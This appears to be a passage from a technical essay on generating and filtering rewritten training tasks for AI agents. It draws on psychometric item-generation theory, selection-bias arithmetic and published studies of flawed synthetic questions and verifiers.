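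Lue Chee Lip and colleagues suggest, but have not run, an experiment that would help to distinguish missing information from missing skill. The experimenter adds hints in small steps while keeping the agent, environment and verifier fixed. In the shop task, adding the words "day first" would raise the pass rate from 50% to 100%. Such a large gain from a small hint suggests that the instruction was underspecified, while a task the agent passes only with extensive guidance is more likely to be hard in itself. But a one-line hint can also supply the key idea in a well-specified problem, so a large gain does not prove that information was missing.

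### How selection changes the share of defective tasks

A loop's designer will want to know whether the acceptance rule leaves the training set cleaner or dirtier than the rewriter's raw output. Bayes' rule gives the answer. Let $d$ be the share of candidate rewrites that are defective, $r_d$ the chance that the rule accepts a defective one, and $r_s$ the chance that it accepts a sound one. The defective share of the accepted tasks is

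$$\frac{d\,r_d}{d\,r_d+(1-d)\,r_s}.$$

Take 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are defective, and suppose the rule accepts half of the defective ones and 30% of the sound ones. It admits 50 defective tasks and 270 sound ones, and the defective share rises from 10% to about 16%. Other acceptance rates give other results:

| Acceptance rate, defective | Acceptance rate, sound | Defective share, starting from 10% |
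|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2% |

Selecting tasks by pass rate lowers the share of defective tasks when the rule accepts sound tasks more often than defective ones. That is plausible if most defects make a task impossible, since the lower threshold removes impossible tasks. It is less plausible if many sound rewrites fall outside the accepted range, for example because the rewriter changed a number and the pass rate stayed at 100%, while tasks with vague instructions fall inside it.

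Suppose every defective rewrite is either an unsolvable task, which the rule never accepts, or a two-readings task, which it accepts 96% of the time. If the rule accepts 30% of sound rewrites, selection lowers the defective share only when more than 69% of the defective rewrites are unsolvable. With a better rewriter, 60% of whose sound rewrites are accepted, that threshold drops to 38%. The filter is therefore more useful against defects when more of the rewriter's sound tasks hit the target.

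Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built *R-Zero* to train a model on mathematics without any outside data. One copy of the model writes questions, and another copy answers each of them ten times. As in D2Evo, the most common answer serves as the key, and a question enters the training set if between three and seven of the ten answers match it. The researchers describe this filter as implicit quality control, on the grounds that very low agreement often means the question is ambiguous or ill-posed. When they removed the filter, the average score fell from 49.1 to 47.4 on mathematics benchmarks and from 31.2 to 26.7 on general reasoning. The filter evidently helped, but it also discards questions that are too easy, and the comparison does not show whether the benefit came from removing flawed questions or easy ones.

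*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with some of the same authors, tested the quality claim directly. The researchers sampled 200 of R-Zero's questions from each of five rounds and had GPT-5.6-Sol judge whether each was valid. Questions with missing conditions or contradictory assumptions, for example, counted as invalid. Before filtering, the share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that the filter kept, only 27.6% were valid.

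The filter raised the share of invalid questions from 60.5% to 72.4%. By Bayes' rule, invalid questions passed it 1.7 times as often as valid ones, close to the ratio in the example with acceptance rates of 0.5 and 0.3. The figure may not apply to a loop with an independent verifier, because R-Zero's filter uses agreement among the solver's own answers, and a question with no correct answer is likely to produce scattered answers and therefore moderate agreement. The validity judgements also come from a single model, though a strong one.

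Li and colleagues then tested whether the invalid questions did harm. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of 1,273 questions, which shared 766 valid questions. One set also included 507 invalid questions, and the other included versions of those 507 that GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired while trying to keep the subject and difficulty unchanged. Scores were similar early in training and then separated, ending at 49.9 with the repaired questions and 46.5 with the invalid ones. A strong model's repairs may have improved the questions in other ways too, but this is a much more direct test of the harm from invalid questions than the comparison with and without the filter, because the sets are the same size and share most of their content.

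The answer keys deteriorated as well. Huang and colleagues compared R-Zero's keys with answers from GPT-4o, which they treated as correct, for 200 questions from each of the first three rounds. Agreement fell from 79% to 69% and then to 63%. The accuracy of one fixed version of the solver also fell from 59% to 47% over the same three sets, and they take this as confirmation that the questions had become harder. This confirmation is weaker than it appears, because ill-posed questions would produce the same decline. Two models have little reason to agree when a question has no answer. Given what Li and colleagues found, some of R-Zero's added difficulty probably came from ill-posed questions.

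R-Zero's scores eventually collapsed, but Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong answer keys were not the main cause. A 0.6-billion-parameter solver began to decline when about 71% of its keys were right, while a 4-billion-parameter solver kept improving until only 49% were right. These percentages come from a separate check against a Gemini model's answers.

### Whether the added difficulty belongs to the construct

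Ambiguity can account for much of what looks like added difficulty in programming problems. In *InfoSynth*, Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write new Python problems by altering or combining existing ones. The model also wrote a solution and tests for each problem and revised them until the solution passed the tests. Yet many of the problem statements left out something the tests required, such as whether a function should return None or −1 for an empty array. A solution and tests written by the same model can easily share an assumption that the problem statement never mentions.

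Garg and colleagues therefore had a model read the tests and add the missing edge cases to each problem statement. They report that this raised accuracy by 5–15% for most of the models they tested. One set of problems came from instructions to write harder versions of MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises. Garg and colleagues clarified both the original exercises and the harder versions, so the accuracy gap between the two can be measured before and after clarification.

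| Model | Accuracy gap between original and harder problems, before clarification | After clarification |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 18.8 points | 7.5 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.3 points | 14.2 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9 points | 10.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.9 points | 30.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 25.2 points | 28.2 points |

Clarifying the tasks removed 60% of the apparent increase in difficulty for o4-mini, but little or none for the two small Qwen models. A likely explanation is that o4-mini could already write most of the programs, so unstated conventions caused a larger share of its failures. If so, the same vague task measures programming less well as the policy improves.

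On harder problems derived from the programming site LeetCode, however, clarification slightly lowered the accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-7B. The added sentences may also have revealed more than the format, because the model that wrote them had access to the tests. A manual check of 100 problems from each set found no changes to the core question.

The difficulty that remains after clarification may still come from a different skill. In one of Garg and colleagues' examples, a function that filters students by height and width becomes one that filters passwords by the students' measurements and by four rules about characters. This change requires more bookkeeping but no new ideas, and would suit a construct such as careful implementation. In another example, finding the perimeter of a rectangle becomes finding the area of a rhombus and checking whether the rhombus is also a square.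 If the construct is basic programming, this second change is construct drift, because the task now also requires geometry. The new task is also faulty, because the check is supposed to use the side lengths, which are equal in every rhombus and so can't show whether it is a square.

Some systems add misleading material on purpose. *EvolMathEval* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from small systems of equations with known solutions, turns them into word problems, and inserts irrelevant facts, vague relationships and false shortcuts. In one published example, the equations give 5 pencils, 7 milk bottles, 20 cups and 11 hats. The inserted hint is that the number of hats "might be greater than" twice the number of pencils minus 7.5. A solver that treats this hint as an equation gets 2.5 hats. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the wrong answers to problems with this type of shortcut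 followed the shortcut.

Such a problem tests whether a solver can tell a firm condition from a vague one, which is a reasonable construct and matters for work with real documents. But if the construct is solving systems of equations, the shortcut adds construct-irrelevant difficulty. The system's difficulty score makes this worse. Its weights come from correlations with model accuracy. The proportion of text with no mathematical content has the largest positive weight, while the numbers of equations and variables have negative weights. The system alters low-scoring problems again, so the selection favours padding over mathematics because padding was the better predictor of failure.

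The check on these problems can also miss conflicts between the added text and the original formulas. It confirms that the formulas are still present, and 99.3% of the problems pass. In the same example, one sentence begins by supposing that the milk bottles and hats together equal the number of cups, but the equations give 18 milk bottles and hats and 20 cups. A careful reader will treat the sentence as a hypothetical and ignore it, but a solver that takes it as a further condition has a contradictory problem.

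Applying the method to GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, lowered the average accuracy of twelve models to 42%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may be harder to mislead. Still, a loop that targets a range of pass rates would reward a result like this.

Selecting questions because models fail them can let in defective questions. Humanity's Last Exam was built from difficult academic questions that leading models had answered wrongly. For *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts rechecked all 2,500 questions, using models' answers as supporting evidence. They confirmed 668 as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions had errors only in the written explanation, which does not affect scores. When the answer itself was defective, it was usually incorrect; incorrect answers made up about 70% of answer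 defects in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine.

Models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52% on these questions and from 33% to 43% on the whole benchmark. The flawed questions had therefore looked much harder than the rest before they were corrected. Some of the gain may reflect the method, because disagreement with models helped to identify suspect answers, which could bias the corrections towards answers that models give. However, experts made the final decisions, and a gain this large is hard to explain unless many of the original answers were wrong. The difficulty that comes from a wrong answer key is not part of any academic skill.

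A wrong answer key makes a correct solver fail, so a screen that keeps only questions the solver fails will accept nearly every question with a wrong key. If the screen also accepts 20% of sound questions, defective questions that make up 10% of submissions will make up 36% of the benchmark. A training loop that requires a minimum pass rate would discard most of these defective questions, because the policy would rarely match a wrong key. It would keep those where the policy makes the same mistake as the key in some of its rollouts, and training would reinforce that mistake.

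## Stating which features of a task may change

Educational test developers faced the problem of automatic rewriting long before anyone trained language models on rewritten tasks. They want to turn a few good questions into thousands of new ones that measure the same skill. Their main safeguard is to write down, before generating any questions, which features of a question may change and how each change should affect its difficulty.

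### Templates with slots

In *Automated Item Generation*, Gierl and Lai (2025) describe the usual procedure in three steps. Developers first write an item model, a template that marks which parts of a question may vary. They then list the content that can fill those parts. Finally, a program combines the content into new questions, sometimes thousands from a single model.

*Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering* (Gierl, Zhou and Alves, 2008) gives an example from school mathematics. Ann has paid $1,525 to plant a square lawn at $45 per square metre, and the student has to find the length of a side. Dividing the payment by the price gives the area, and the square root of the area gives 5.8 metres. In the item model, the payment and the price can vary, so three payments and two prices yield six questions. In a second model, the lawn's shape can vary too.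 If the lawn is circular, the student has to find its radius, which also requires dividing the area by π before taking the square root.

In the terms Irvine introduced, the payment and the price are incidental features, which should not affect difficulty, and the shape is a radical feature, which should. Questions with the same radicals but different incidentals are isomorphs. Bejar and Yocom (1991) applied this idea to a test of spatial ability in *A Generative Approach to the Modeling of Isomorphic Hidden-Figure Items*. Bejar, Lawless and colleagues (2003), in *A feasibility study of on-the-fly item generation in adaptive testing*, later examined whether a computer could produce isomorphs of questions from the Graduate Record Examination, an American admissions test, while a person was taking it.

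Calling a feature incidental is a prediction, and it may hold only for some values. If Ann had paid $1,440 at $40 per square metre, the lawn would measure 36 square metres and most students could find the square root in their heads. *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* gives a similar case, a test in which people memorise lists of numbers. The length of the numbers is the radical, and the digits are incidental, but only if the developers exclude memorable numbers such as 222.

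A radical feature affects a task's difficulty, but not necessarily through the skill the task is meant to measure. The circular lawn is harder partly because the student has to know the formula for a circle's area, which is relevant to a test of geometry but not to a test of square roots. Gierl and colleagues acknowledge that a radical may also change a test's dimensionality, the number of distinct abilities that its scores reflect. A rewriting loop therefore needs a further category for features that have to stay fixed because changing them would alter the difficulty for reasons unrelated to the intended skill.

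How much developers can safely change depends on how well they understand the task. If they have a detailed model of the solver's mental steps, which Gierl and colleagues call strong theory, they can vary the radicals (features that affect difficulty) and predict the resulting difficulty. In 2008 such theories existed for only a few kinds of task, such as mentally rotating objects. With weak theory, developers start from a question that has already worked and vary only its incidentals (features that don't affect difficulty). RLAnything rewrites tasks to change their difficulty without a theory of what makes them hard.

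### Difficulty as a weighted sum of features

Gerhard Fischer's linear logistic test model, published in 1973, connects features to difficulty. The Rasch model gives every item a difficulty $b_i$ of its own. Fischer's model replaces it with a sum over features:

$$b_i = \sum_j q_{ij}\,\eta_j$$

Here $q_{ij}$ is the amount of feature $j$ in item $i$, and $\eta_j$ is the difficulty that one unit of the feature adds. *Mental Rotation Performance*, which applies the model to puzzles about rotated objects, treats each $\eta_j$ as a regression coefficient. The Q-matrix is the table of all the $q_{ij}$. In *Automatic Generation of Number Series Reasoning Items of High Difficulty*, it describes 18 item models by ten features. The simplest item model, a whole-number sequence with a constant difference, has a zero in every column and serves as the baseline.

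Suppose an agent in a simulated home has to find a mug in one of two cupboards, wash it and put it on the desk. The task is meant to measure planning, the ability to put actions in an order that works. This seed task has a baseline difficulty of 0, and the agent's ability is 2. Under invented weights, a rewrite's difficulty rises by 1.0 for each extra step to plan, 0.2 for each extra place to search, and 2.0 for ambiguous wording.

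| Task | Extra steps | Extra places | Ambiguous wording | Difficulty | Predicted pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 88% |
| The agent must also switch on the coffee machine and fill the mug | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| The instruction says to put the mug "where it belongs" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 50% |
| The mug may be in any of twelve cupboards | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 50% |

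All three rewrites have the same predicted pass rate, but for different reasons. The coffee task is harder because it needs a longer plan. The task with the vague instruction needs the same plan as the seed task, but agents fail it more often because some put the mug back in the kitchen when the verifier checks the desk. The task with twelve cupboards is harder because the agent has to search them, and searching may or may not be part of the intended skill.

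In Fischer's model, a feature adds the same difficulty for every solver. The model predicts a pass rate of 88% on all three rewrites for a policy with an ability of 4. That is plausible for the coffee task. But if nothing in the home shows where the mug belongs and the agent chooses between two places at random, even perfect planning can't raise the pass rate above 50%. The weight of 2.0 for ambiguity would fit the first case reasonably well and the second badly.

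Real weights have to be estimated from results on many tasks whose features vary independently. If every rewrite with a longer plan also had a vaguer instruction, no analysis of those results could separate the two effects. The listed features also rarely account for all of a task's difficulty. Geerlings (2011) describes a less restrictive version of the model that includes an error term for the rest.

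### What an item requires and what its scores go with

*Cognitive Design Principles and the Successful Performer* (Embretson, 1996) distinguishes two aspects of construct validity. Construct representation concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge that people use to solve an item. For the mug task, evidence of it would show that agents have to put several actions in order. Nomothetic span concerns how test scores relate to other measures. Evidence of it would show that agents that succeed on the mug task also tend to succeed on other planning tasks.

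Embretson compared two tests that show a flat pattern and ask which solid object it makes when folded. In one, an older commercial test, many wrong options had markings that did not match the pattern, so a person could rule them out by comparing details in words, without mentally folding anything. Embretson had designed the newer test so that its wrong options can't be ruled out this way, and its difficulty comes from the rotation and folding involved.

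The study randomly assigned 209 undergraduates to start with one test or the other, and all of them then took eight other tests of spatial and verbal ability. After removing extreme scores, Embretson analysed the scores of 187 students and concluded that the new design had substantially reduced the influence of verbal ability. That conclusion depends on a factor model that separates the verbal part of each score from the spatial part. The simple correlations with the four verbal tests hardly differ, at 0.23 to 0.41 for the older test and 0.21 to 0.44 for the newer one. The analysis of the items is stronger evidence because it shows that the shortcut is present in one test and absent from the other.

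A rewriter can create or remove such a shortcut without changing the instruction. Suppose the task is to find the date on which a shop took the most money, and the rewriter generates new sales figures in which the largest single sale happens to fall on that date. A policy can then find the right date by looking for the largest sale, without adding up each day's sales. The instruction, answer format and verifier are unchanged, but the task no longer requires the analysis it was meant to test.

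### Sorting the edits in RLAnything

Wang and colleagues' rewriting prompt for the household game is close to an item model. Its slots are the object and the receptacle, and it restricts what can fill them. For example, the receptacle must be able to hold the object, and in a cleaning task the object must be washable. The desktop prompt is looser because it lets the rewriter word the instruction freely. Neither prompt specifies the skill that a task is supposed to train, so someone still has to define that skill before anyone can judge whether an edit is legitimate.

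| Edit | Suits a construct such as | Does not suit a construct such as |
|---|---|---|
| Also rename the copied column | Operating a spreadsheet program | Copying data between sheets |
| Fetch a rarer object | Getting things done in an unfamiliar home | Planning the order of actions |
| Add a hint about which field goes where in a pivot table | Carrying out known steps in a spreadsheet program | Working out how to build a table from a description |
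| Make the instruction vaguer | Inferring what a user wants from clues in the files | Carrying out a clear request |

The added hint makes the task easier because the policy no longer has to work out that "Promotion" belongs in the column fields. The hint may still be useful as temporary support in training, but a task set full of such hints would underrepresent the skill of designing a table.

Even for the construct in its row, a vaguer instruction is suitable only if the files contain a clue to the intended meaning or the verifier accepts every reasonable interpretation. The same condition applies to the example with two output folders.

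The hardest edit to judge is the one that made the target object rarer. In the game with the remote control, the policy spent most of its steps searching, and the rewriter made the target rarer to lengthen the search. This edit is a proper radical if the construct is getting things done in an unfamiliar home, since searching is a large part of that, but if the construct is planning, the edit makes most of the task's difficulty irrelevant. A designer has to choose between these constructs before seeing the pass rates, because almost any edit looks legitimate under a construct chosen afterwards to fit it.

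Rarity is also an imprecise measure of how much searching a task needs. If $k$ copies of an object lie in different places, chosen at random from $n$, an agent that searches in random order checks $(n+1)/(k+1)$ places on average to find one. In a home with 20 places, that is seven places for two copies and about five for three. When the rewriter replaced the potato with a cup, the number of copies rose only from two to three, but the pass rate quadrupled. A quarter less searching seems too little to explain that. Chance may explain part of it, and potatoes and cups may also differ in where they are usually kept and whether the agent has to open something to reach them. Changing the object in the task's single object slot therefore changes several features at once.

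In a cleaner example from the desktop templates, the policy must fill every blank cell in four columns with the value from the cell above, and an easier version requires the same operation in only one column. Whether the number of columns is a radical (a feature that affects difficulty) depends on the policy. Four columns may be no harder than one for a policy that fills the whole range with a single formula.

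### What validation studies have established

*Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) describes how test questions are conventionally developed and checked before they count towards a score. Developers define the trait to be measured, and subject experts outline the mental processes that a question should involve. Writers draft the questions, and independent experts review them for accuracy and fairness and send back the ones that need revision. A field test then estimates each question's difficulty and checks that the questions measure a common ability. Automatic generation saves most of this work if a question's features predict its difficulty well enough.

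When templates are based on a theory of the task, their features can predict how difficult the resulting items will be. Embretson cites an earlier study of mathematical problem solving in which features chosen to reflect the difficulty of each mental process predicted item difficulty well. To see what this would mean for a loop, suppose that predicted and observed difficulties correlate at 0.90 and that task difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.5 units. The typical prediction error is then 0.65 units. About two-thirds of the tasks aimed at a pass rate of 50% would have true pass rates between 34% and 66%, and nearly all would fall between 20% and 80%.

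In *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models*, Loe, Sun and colleagues (2018) looked for both of Embretson's kinds of evidence. Their generator builds number series from five hypothesised mental operations, and they evaluated eleven of its item models. A single factor accounted for performance, and all the operations significantly predicted difficulty. To examine nomothetic span, they also gave people a separate 16-item ability test.

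Successful predictions count as evidence about the construct because the theory could have turned out wrong. *Development and Validation of the Computerised Adaptive Beat Alignment Test (CA-BAT)* makes this argument for a test of musical beat perception. The theory predicts that beeps that almost match the beat are harder to reject. If they are, the result supports both the theory and the test. But a high correlation alone does not show that the tasks are valid. For a set of badly worded tasks, adding a column for ambiguous wording to the Q-matrix would improve the predictions without making the tasks valid.

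The evidence is more mixed for questions that language models write without a template. In one of the largest field studies, *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*, Isley, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3-mini the syllabus and past assignments of a college course and had it write multiple-choice questions. The same model also judged the questions, and its verdicts went into the prompt for later ones. It rejected a question for a biochemistry laboratory course that asked which mistake would get a final report returned ungraded. That question tests knowledge of the course rules rather than biochemistry.

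The study covered 91 classes and 1,686 students. In 71 classes, 1,208 students took a ten-question exam that the model had written for their course. In 20 statistics classes, the other 478 took ten questions from a practice exam for Advanced Placement, a programme of college-level courses in American high schools. All the students had taken a common test of quantitative reasoning at the start of the semester, so Isley and colleagues could put both groups on one scale.

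| | Questions by the language model | Questions by human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 39% |
| Average difficulty | −0.45 | 0.35 |
| Average discrimination | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Discrimination measures how sharply a question separates stronger students from weaker ones. The 95% interval for the difference in discrimination runs from −0.09 to 0.25, so the two sets separated students about equally well. The model was less successful at hitting a target difficulty. The prompt specified an average score of about 50% and the judge kept the ten questions it rated hardest, yet students answered 60% correctly.

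These results provide little evidence about which skill the questions measure. Isley and colleagues did not assign the exams at random, and the expert questions covered only statistics. Their statistical model also estimates a single ability for each student from the reasoning test and the course exam together, so a chemistry question that mostly required general quantitative reasoning could have high discrimination. A comparison with course grades or with another test of the same subject would have provided evidence of nomothetic span, but they report neither.

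Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic item generation for personality situational judgment tests with large language models*, compared personality questions written by GPT-4 with an established questionnaire. Each GPT-4 question describes a situation and asks what the person would do. In the version published in 2026, 443 adults answered 40 of them, eight for each of five personality traits, and completed the questionnaire on the same traits. The correlations between matching traits ranged from 0.36 to 0.68.

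The result was weakest for compliance. Scores on the generated compliance questions correlated at 0.36 with the questionnaire's compliance scale, slightly less than the 0.39 they reached with its scales for gregariousness and for openness to ideas. The generated questions and the questionnaire's scale both measured compliance unreliably, which lowers correlations. The standard correction for unreliability raises the matching correlation to 0.63 and the other two to about 0.55. Li and colleagues suggest that the two formats also capture partly different things, since choosing an action in a described situation may draw on knowledge of what works there.

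The same paper has the most direct evidence on whether writing down the construct helps. Seven doctoral students in psychology judged whether each question's situation was necessary for revealing the intended trait. Their judgments were scored from −1 to 1, where 0 means that half said yes. Questions averaged 0.14 when the prompt gave instructions and examples but no detailed explanation of the trait. A prompt that defined the trait and described typical behaviour raised the average to 0.67, and a refined version reached 0.76. In this comparison, each prompt produced only seven questions, and the better prompts also differed in other ways, so the definition may explain only part of the improvement. Even with the best prompt, 25% of 200 questions from ChatGPT-5 fell below the usual threshold, which required six of the seven judges to say yes.

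*The creative psychometric item generator* (Laverghetta, Luchini and colleagues, 2024) describes the system most like a rewriting loop. One language model writes problems for a creativity test, language models answer them, and a scoring model rates the originality of the answers. Problems with highly original answers become examples for the next round. Over five rounds, this selection raised the originality scores, in some cases to more than double. Human raters who did not know which round a problem came from found the later problems closer to the ideal complexity but saw little change in difficulty. Laverghetta and colleagues call the problems as valid as those written by people, but caution against using them without more review because no people had taken the test. Whether the problems measure human creativity therefore remains untested.

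### What carries over to training a model

The practice of listing features in advance carries over directly to training tasks for models, but the lists themselves may not, because whether a feature is radical or incidental depends on who solves the task. Longer numbers make a memory test harder for people, but not for a model that can reread them.

Weights also change as the policy learns. A designer can estimate them for one frozen version of the policy by running it on many tasks from a template and regressing success on the task features. Since every rollout comes from the same policy, the regression's constant includes the policy's ability. Suppose further training teaches the policy to search cupboards systematically, and the weight for each extra place falls from 0.2 to 0.05. Ten extra places then add 0.5 units of difficulty instead of 2.0, and the number of places to search is almost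 an incidental feature. Nomothetic span is harder to study with a single policy because its rollouts differ by chance and not in ability, so estimating correlations between skills requires several models.

Everything outside a template's slots stays as the reviewers approved it, so one careful review covers thousands of tasks. A program that rewrites tasks freely can change a feature that nobody thought to list. One compromise is to let it write freely but require it to report which listed features it changed, so that a checker can compare the report with the new task. Restricting it to slots is safer, though a few templates may cover only a narrow part of the intended skill.

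Test developers are also cautious about using new items immediately. *Automatic Generation of Figural Analogies With the IMak Package* reports that 23 generated puzzles fitted the Rasch model and formed a reliable test, but it still advises against using new puzzles from the same program in practice until someone has checked their quality. A training loop can't field-test every task on hundreds of people, but a designer can pilot each template by generating a few dozen tasks, running a frozen policy on them and reading the failures before any of the tasks enter training.

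Testing and training need different kinds of variety. In the research Sommer and Arendasy summarise, people who take a test twice score about 0.4 standard deviations higher the second time if the test is identical, and about 0.2 higher if it is an alternate version. When the alternate version differs only in surface features, the gain is often nearly as large as with the identical test. These gains are limited to narrow, test-specific abilities. If models learn in a similar way, a training set made only of isomorphs, which differ only in surface features, would mostly teach the template. Sommer and Arendasy also want test developers to be able to produce equally difficult items from different combinations of radicals, the features that determine difficulty. A training loop could use such items to vary what makes its tasks hard, provided that every radical belongs to the construct.

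### A specification for one task

The following specification covers the task of finding the date on which a shop took in the most money. A designer would write it before the first rewrite and give it to both the rewriter and whoever checks the rewritten tasks.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Construct | Data analysis: selecting the relevant records and combining them correctly to answer a question |
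| Outside the construct | Knowledge of tax or accounting, guessing an unstated format, searching for hidden files |
| Required in every solution | Adding up sales by day and comparing the totals |
| Radicals | One to three files to combine; zero to three conditions on which sales count, each defined in the instruction; refunds listed as separate records |
| Incidentals | The shop's name, products, dates and amounts, and the order of the rows |
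| Limits on incidentals | No tie for the best day; the largest single sale falls on a different day |
| Fixed | The date format of year-month-day, the location of the files, and the verifier's rule for comparing answers |
| Hints | May name a file or a column; may not give a formula or a daily total |
| Predictions | More files or conditions lower the pass rate; changing only incidentals leaves it about the same; success goes with success on other data-analysis tasks |
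| Before use | A person reviews each template, then reads a frozen policy's failures on 30 tasks made from it |

The rewrite that required the date "in numbers, separated by slashes" violates the entry on fixed features, so the designer can reject it without running any rollouts. A rewrite that splits the sales between two files and subtracts refunds is allowed because it uses two of the listed radicals. A rewrite that counts only sales "in the busy season" is allowed only if the instruction gives the season's first and last dates, since otherwise it would be unclear which sales to include.

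## Checking a rewritten task before it is accepted

A written specification lets a designer reject some rewrites on sight. The rest need checks, and the quickest checks should come first because many generated tasks fail them. In *FACET*, which generates tasks for command-line agents, 7,446 candidates reached validation and 38% passed at the first attempt. After up to five rounds of repair, 82% had passed. Checks range from running a program, which takes seconds or minutes, to having a person read for more than an hour.

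### Running solutions whose outcome is known

The usual first step is to run the reference solution in a clean copy of the environment and see whether the verifier accepts the result. This catches missing files, wrong paths, crashes and tests that contradict the solution. Such faults are common. In one comparison in *FACET*, a simplified pipeline produced 437 complete task packages, and only 78 passed validation. The audit of Terminal-Bench 3 found these faults in tasks submitted to benchmarks too.

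The run compares the solution with the verifier, but doesn't compare either one with the instruction. In an experiment in *FACET*, when a model wrote the verifier before the solution, 24% of the tasks that reached validation passed first time. When it wrote the solution first, and then wrote the verifier with the solution's output in view, 46% passed. Much of that gain probably comes from avoiding real faults, such as a verifier that looks for a file under the wrong name. But a verifier written from the solution's output can also require choices the solution happened to make, such as putting the day before the month, even if the instruction doesn't require them.

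Repairing tasks that fail validation weakens the evidence further. Of the 6,078 tasks that *FACET* accepted, 53% had first failed validation. A repair may fix a real fault or loosen a test until the solution passes, and the final run passes either way. Someone has to compare the tests before and after the repair to tell which happened.

The verifier should reject an empty solution. If it accepts an untouched environment, it is testing for something that was already true. This check takes almost no effort, but it covers only one of many ways to get a task wrong. Incomplete solutions are a harder test of the verifier. In one batch of 96 tasks in *FACET*, 95 had incomplete solutions to try, and these exposed nine verifiers that accepted unfinished work. A designer can also write such solutions on purpose. For the task of totalling monthly sales in euros, a program that prints one row per month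 but ignores the currencies would expose a verifier that checks only the layout.

### Matching the tests to the instruction, and back

A task's instruction and verifier can be mismatched in two ways. If the verifier tests something the instruction leaves out, correct work can fail. If the instruction includes a requirement that no test covers, incomplete work can pass. To find the first problem, a checker looks for the sentence or file that justifies each test. To find the second, the checker looks for a test that would fail if a solver ignored each requirement.

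Suppose a rewrite of the shop task reads: "Find the date on which the shop took the most money after refunds. Save it to answer.txt in numbers, separated by slashes."

| Starting from | Item | Counterpart | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | The file answer.txt exists | "Save it to answer.txt" | Match |
| Verifier | The day comes before the month | None | Unstated requirement |
| Instruction | "The most money" | The date equals the correct one | Match |
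| Instruction | "After refunds" | None, because the same day is best with or without refunds | Untested requirement |

A reader can easily miss the problem in the last row because the verifier compares the date with the right answer. But the verifier also accepts a solution that ignores refunds, so running one reveals the gap immediately.

*QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of mismatch in tasks for web research agents. In its pipeline, one model draws up a tree of criteria and turns it into a question, and a second model writes a Python script that grades answers against the tree. Four graduate students examined 50 of these scripts. Two did not run properly, and six applied the criteria incorrectly. Some of those six imposed requirements that the task never mentions. Others checked an answer's wording but not whether it was true, or failed to mark down an answer that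 cited no sources.

A single requirement missing from the instruction can make an agent fail a whole task. Tasks in *FACET* have 23 tests on average, and an agent must pass them all. The agent passed 89% of individual tests but completed only 21% of tasks, and 54% of its failed rollouts failed just one or two tests. *FACET* attributes these near misses to agents overlooking small requirements. Requirements missing from the instruction would produce the same pattern, so the tests that most often fail alone are good ones to compare with the instruction first.

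Automatic pipelines usually give this kind of reading to a language model. *Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well one did it. In its pipeline, a model calls real online tools, records what they return, and writes a question that the results answer. A judge model then rejects questions that are unclear or unrealistic, have more than one correct answer, or fail other criteria. It kept 5,144 of 9,275 questions. Human annotators examined 50 accepted and 50 rejected questions in random order, without knowing which were which. They judged that 78% of the accepted questions and 38% of the rejected ones had a clear instruction, a single defensible answer, and an answer key that the tool outputs support.

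If these shares hold for the full set, about 60% of the candidates were sound before the filter. The filter raised that to 78%, but it discarded about 28% of the sound questions and left roughly 1,100 flawed ones. The annotators found unsupported answer keys in 20% of the accepted questions. Lu and colleagues describe the keys as correct by construction because they record what real tools returned, but the model that writes the question can still put something in the key that no output supports.

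A rewritten task's instruction and verifier can match perfectly even if the task has undergone construct drift. The debugging rewrite that depends on a tax rule would pass a check for this match if it stated the rule in full and tested it properly.

### Comparing the rewrite with its seed

To detect drift, a checker must compare the rewrite with the seed task. A program can do part of this comparison. For example, if the specification fixes the date format, the program can confirm that the format has not changed. Deciding whether the solver still has to do the same kind of thinking requires judgement, and the best way to decide is to compare the two reference solutions.

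*Code2Math* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes mathematics problems harder and compares each new problem with the original. One agent rewrites the problem, using Python to search for patterns and counterexamples. A second looks for logical errors in the proposed solution. A third receives both problems with their solutions and scores the change from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the solution path is unchanged or easier, and 2 means the problem is harder only because it needs more tedious calculation. The system accepts scores of 3 or higher, which mean the standard method no longer works and the solver needs a new idea.

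The scale therefore separates two sources of added difficulty. Human and model scores agreed fairly well: they were identical for 79% of 145 problems and within one point for 96%.

But the scale gives higher scores to problems that depart further from the seed. That is appropriate if the intended skill is finding the key insight in a competition problem. If the skill is using a particular theorem, a problem that defeats the standard method may no longer need the theorem, yet it would still score highly. A loop that is supposed to preserve a skill should instead check whether both solutions contain the steps that the specification requires. For the shop task, both would have to add up sales by day and compare the totals.

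However, a reference solution shows only one way to solve a task. If the task is to find the day with the highest total sales, and the new figures put the largest single sale on that day, a model can answer correctly by finding the largest sale. The comparison misses this shortcut because the reference solution still adds up each day's sales.

### Withholding what the task is supposed to require

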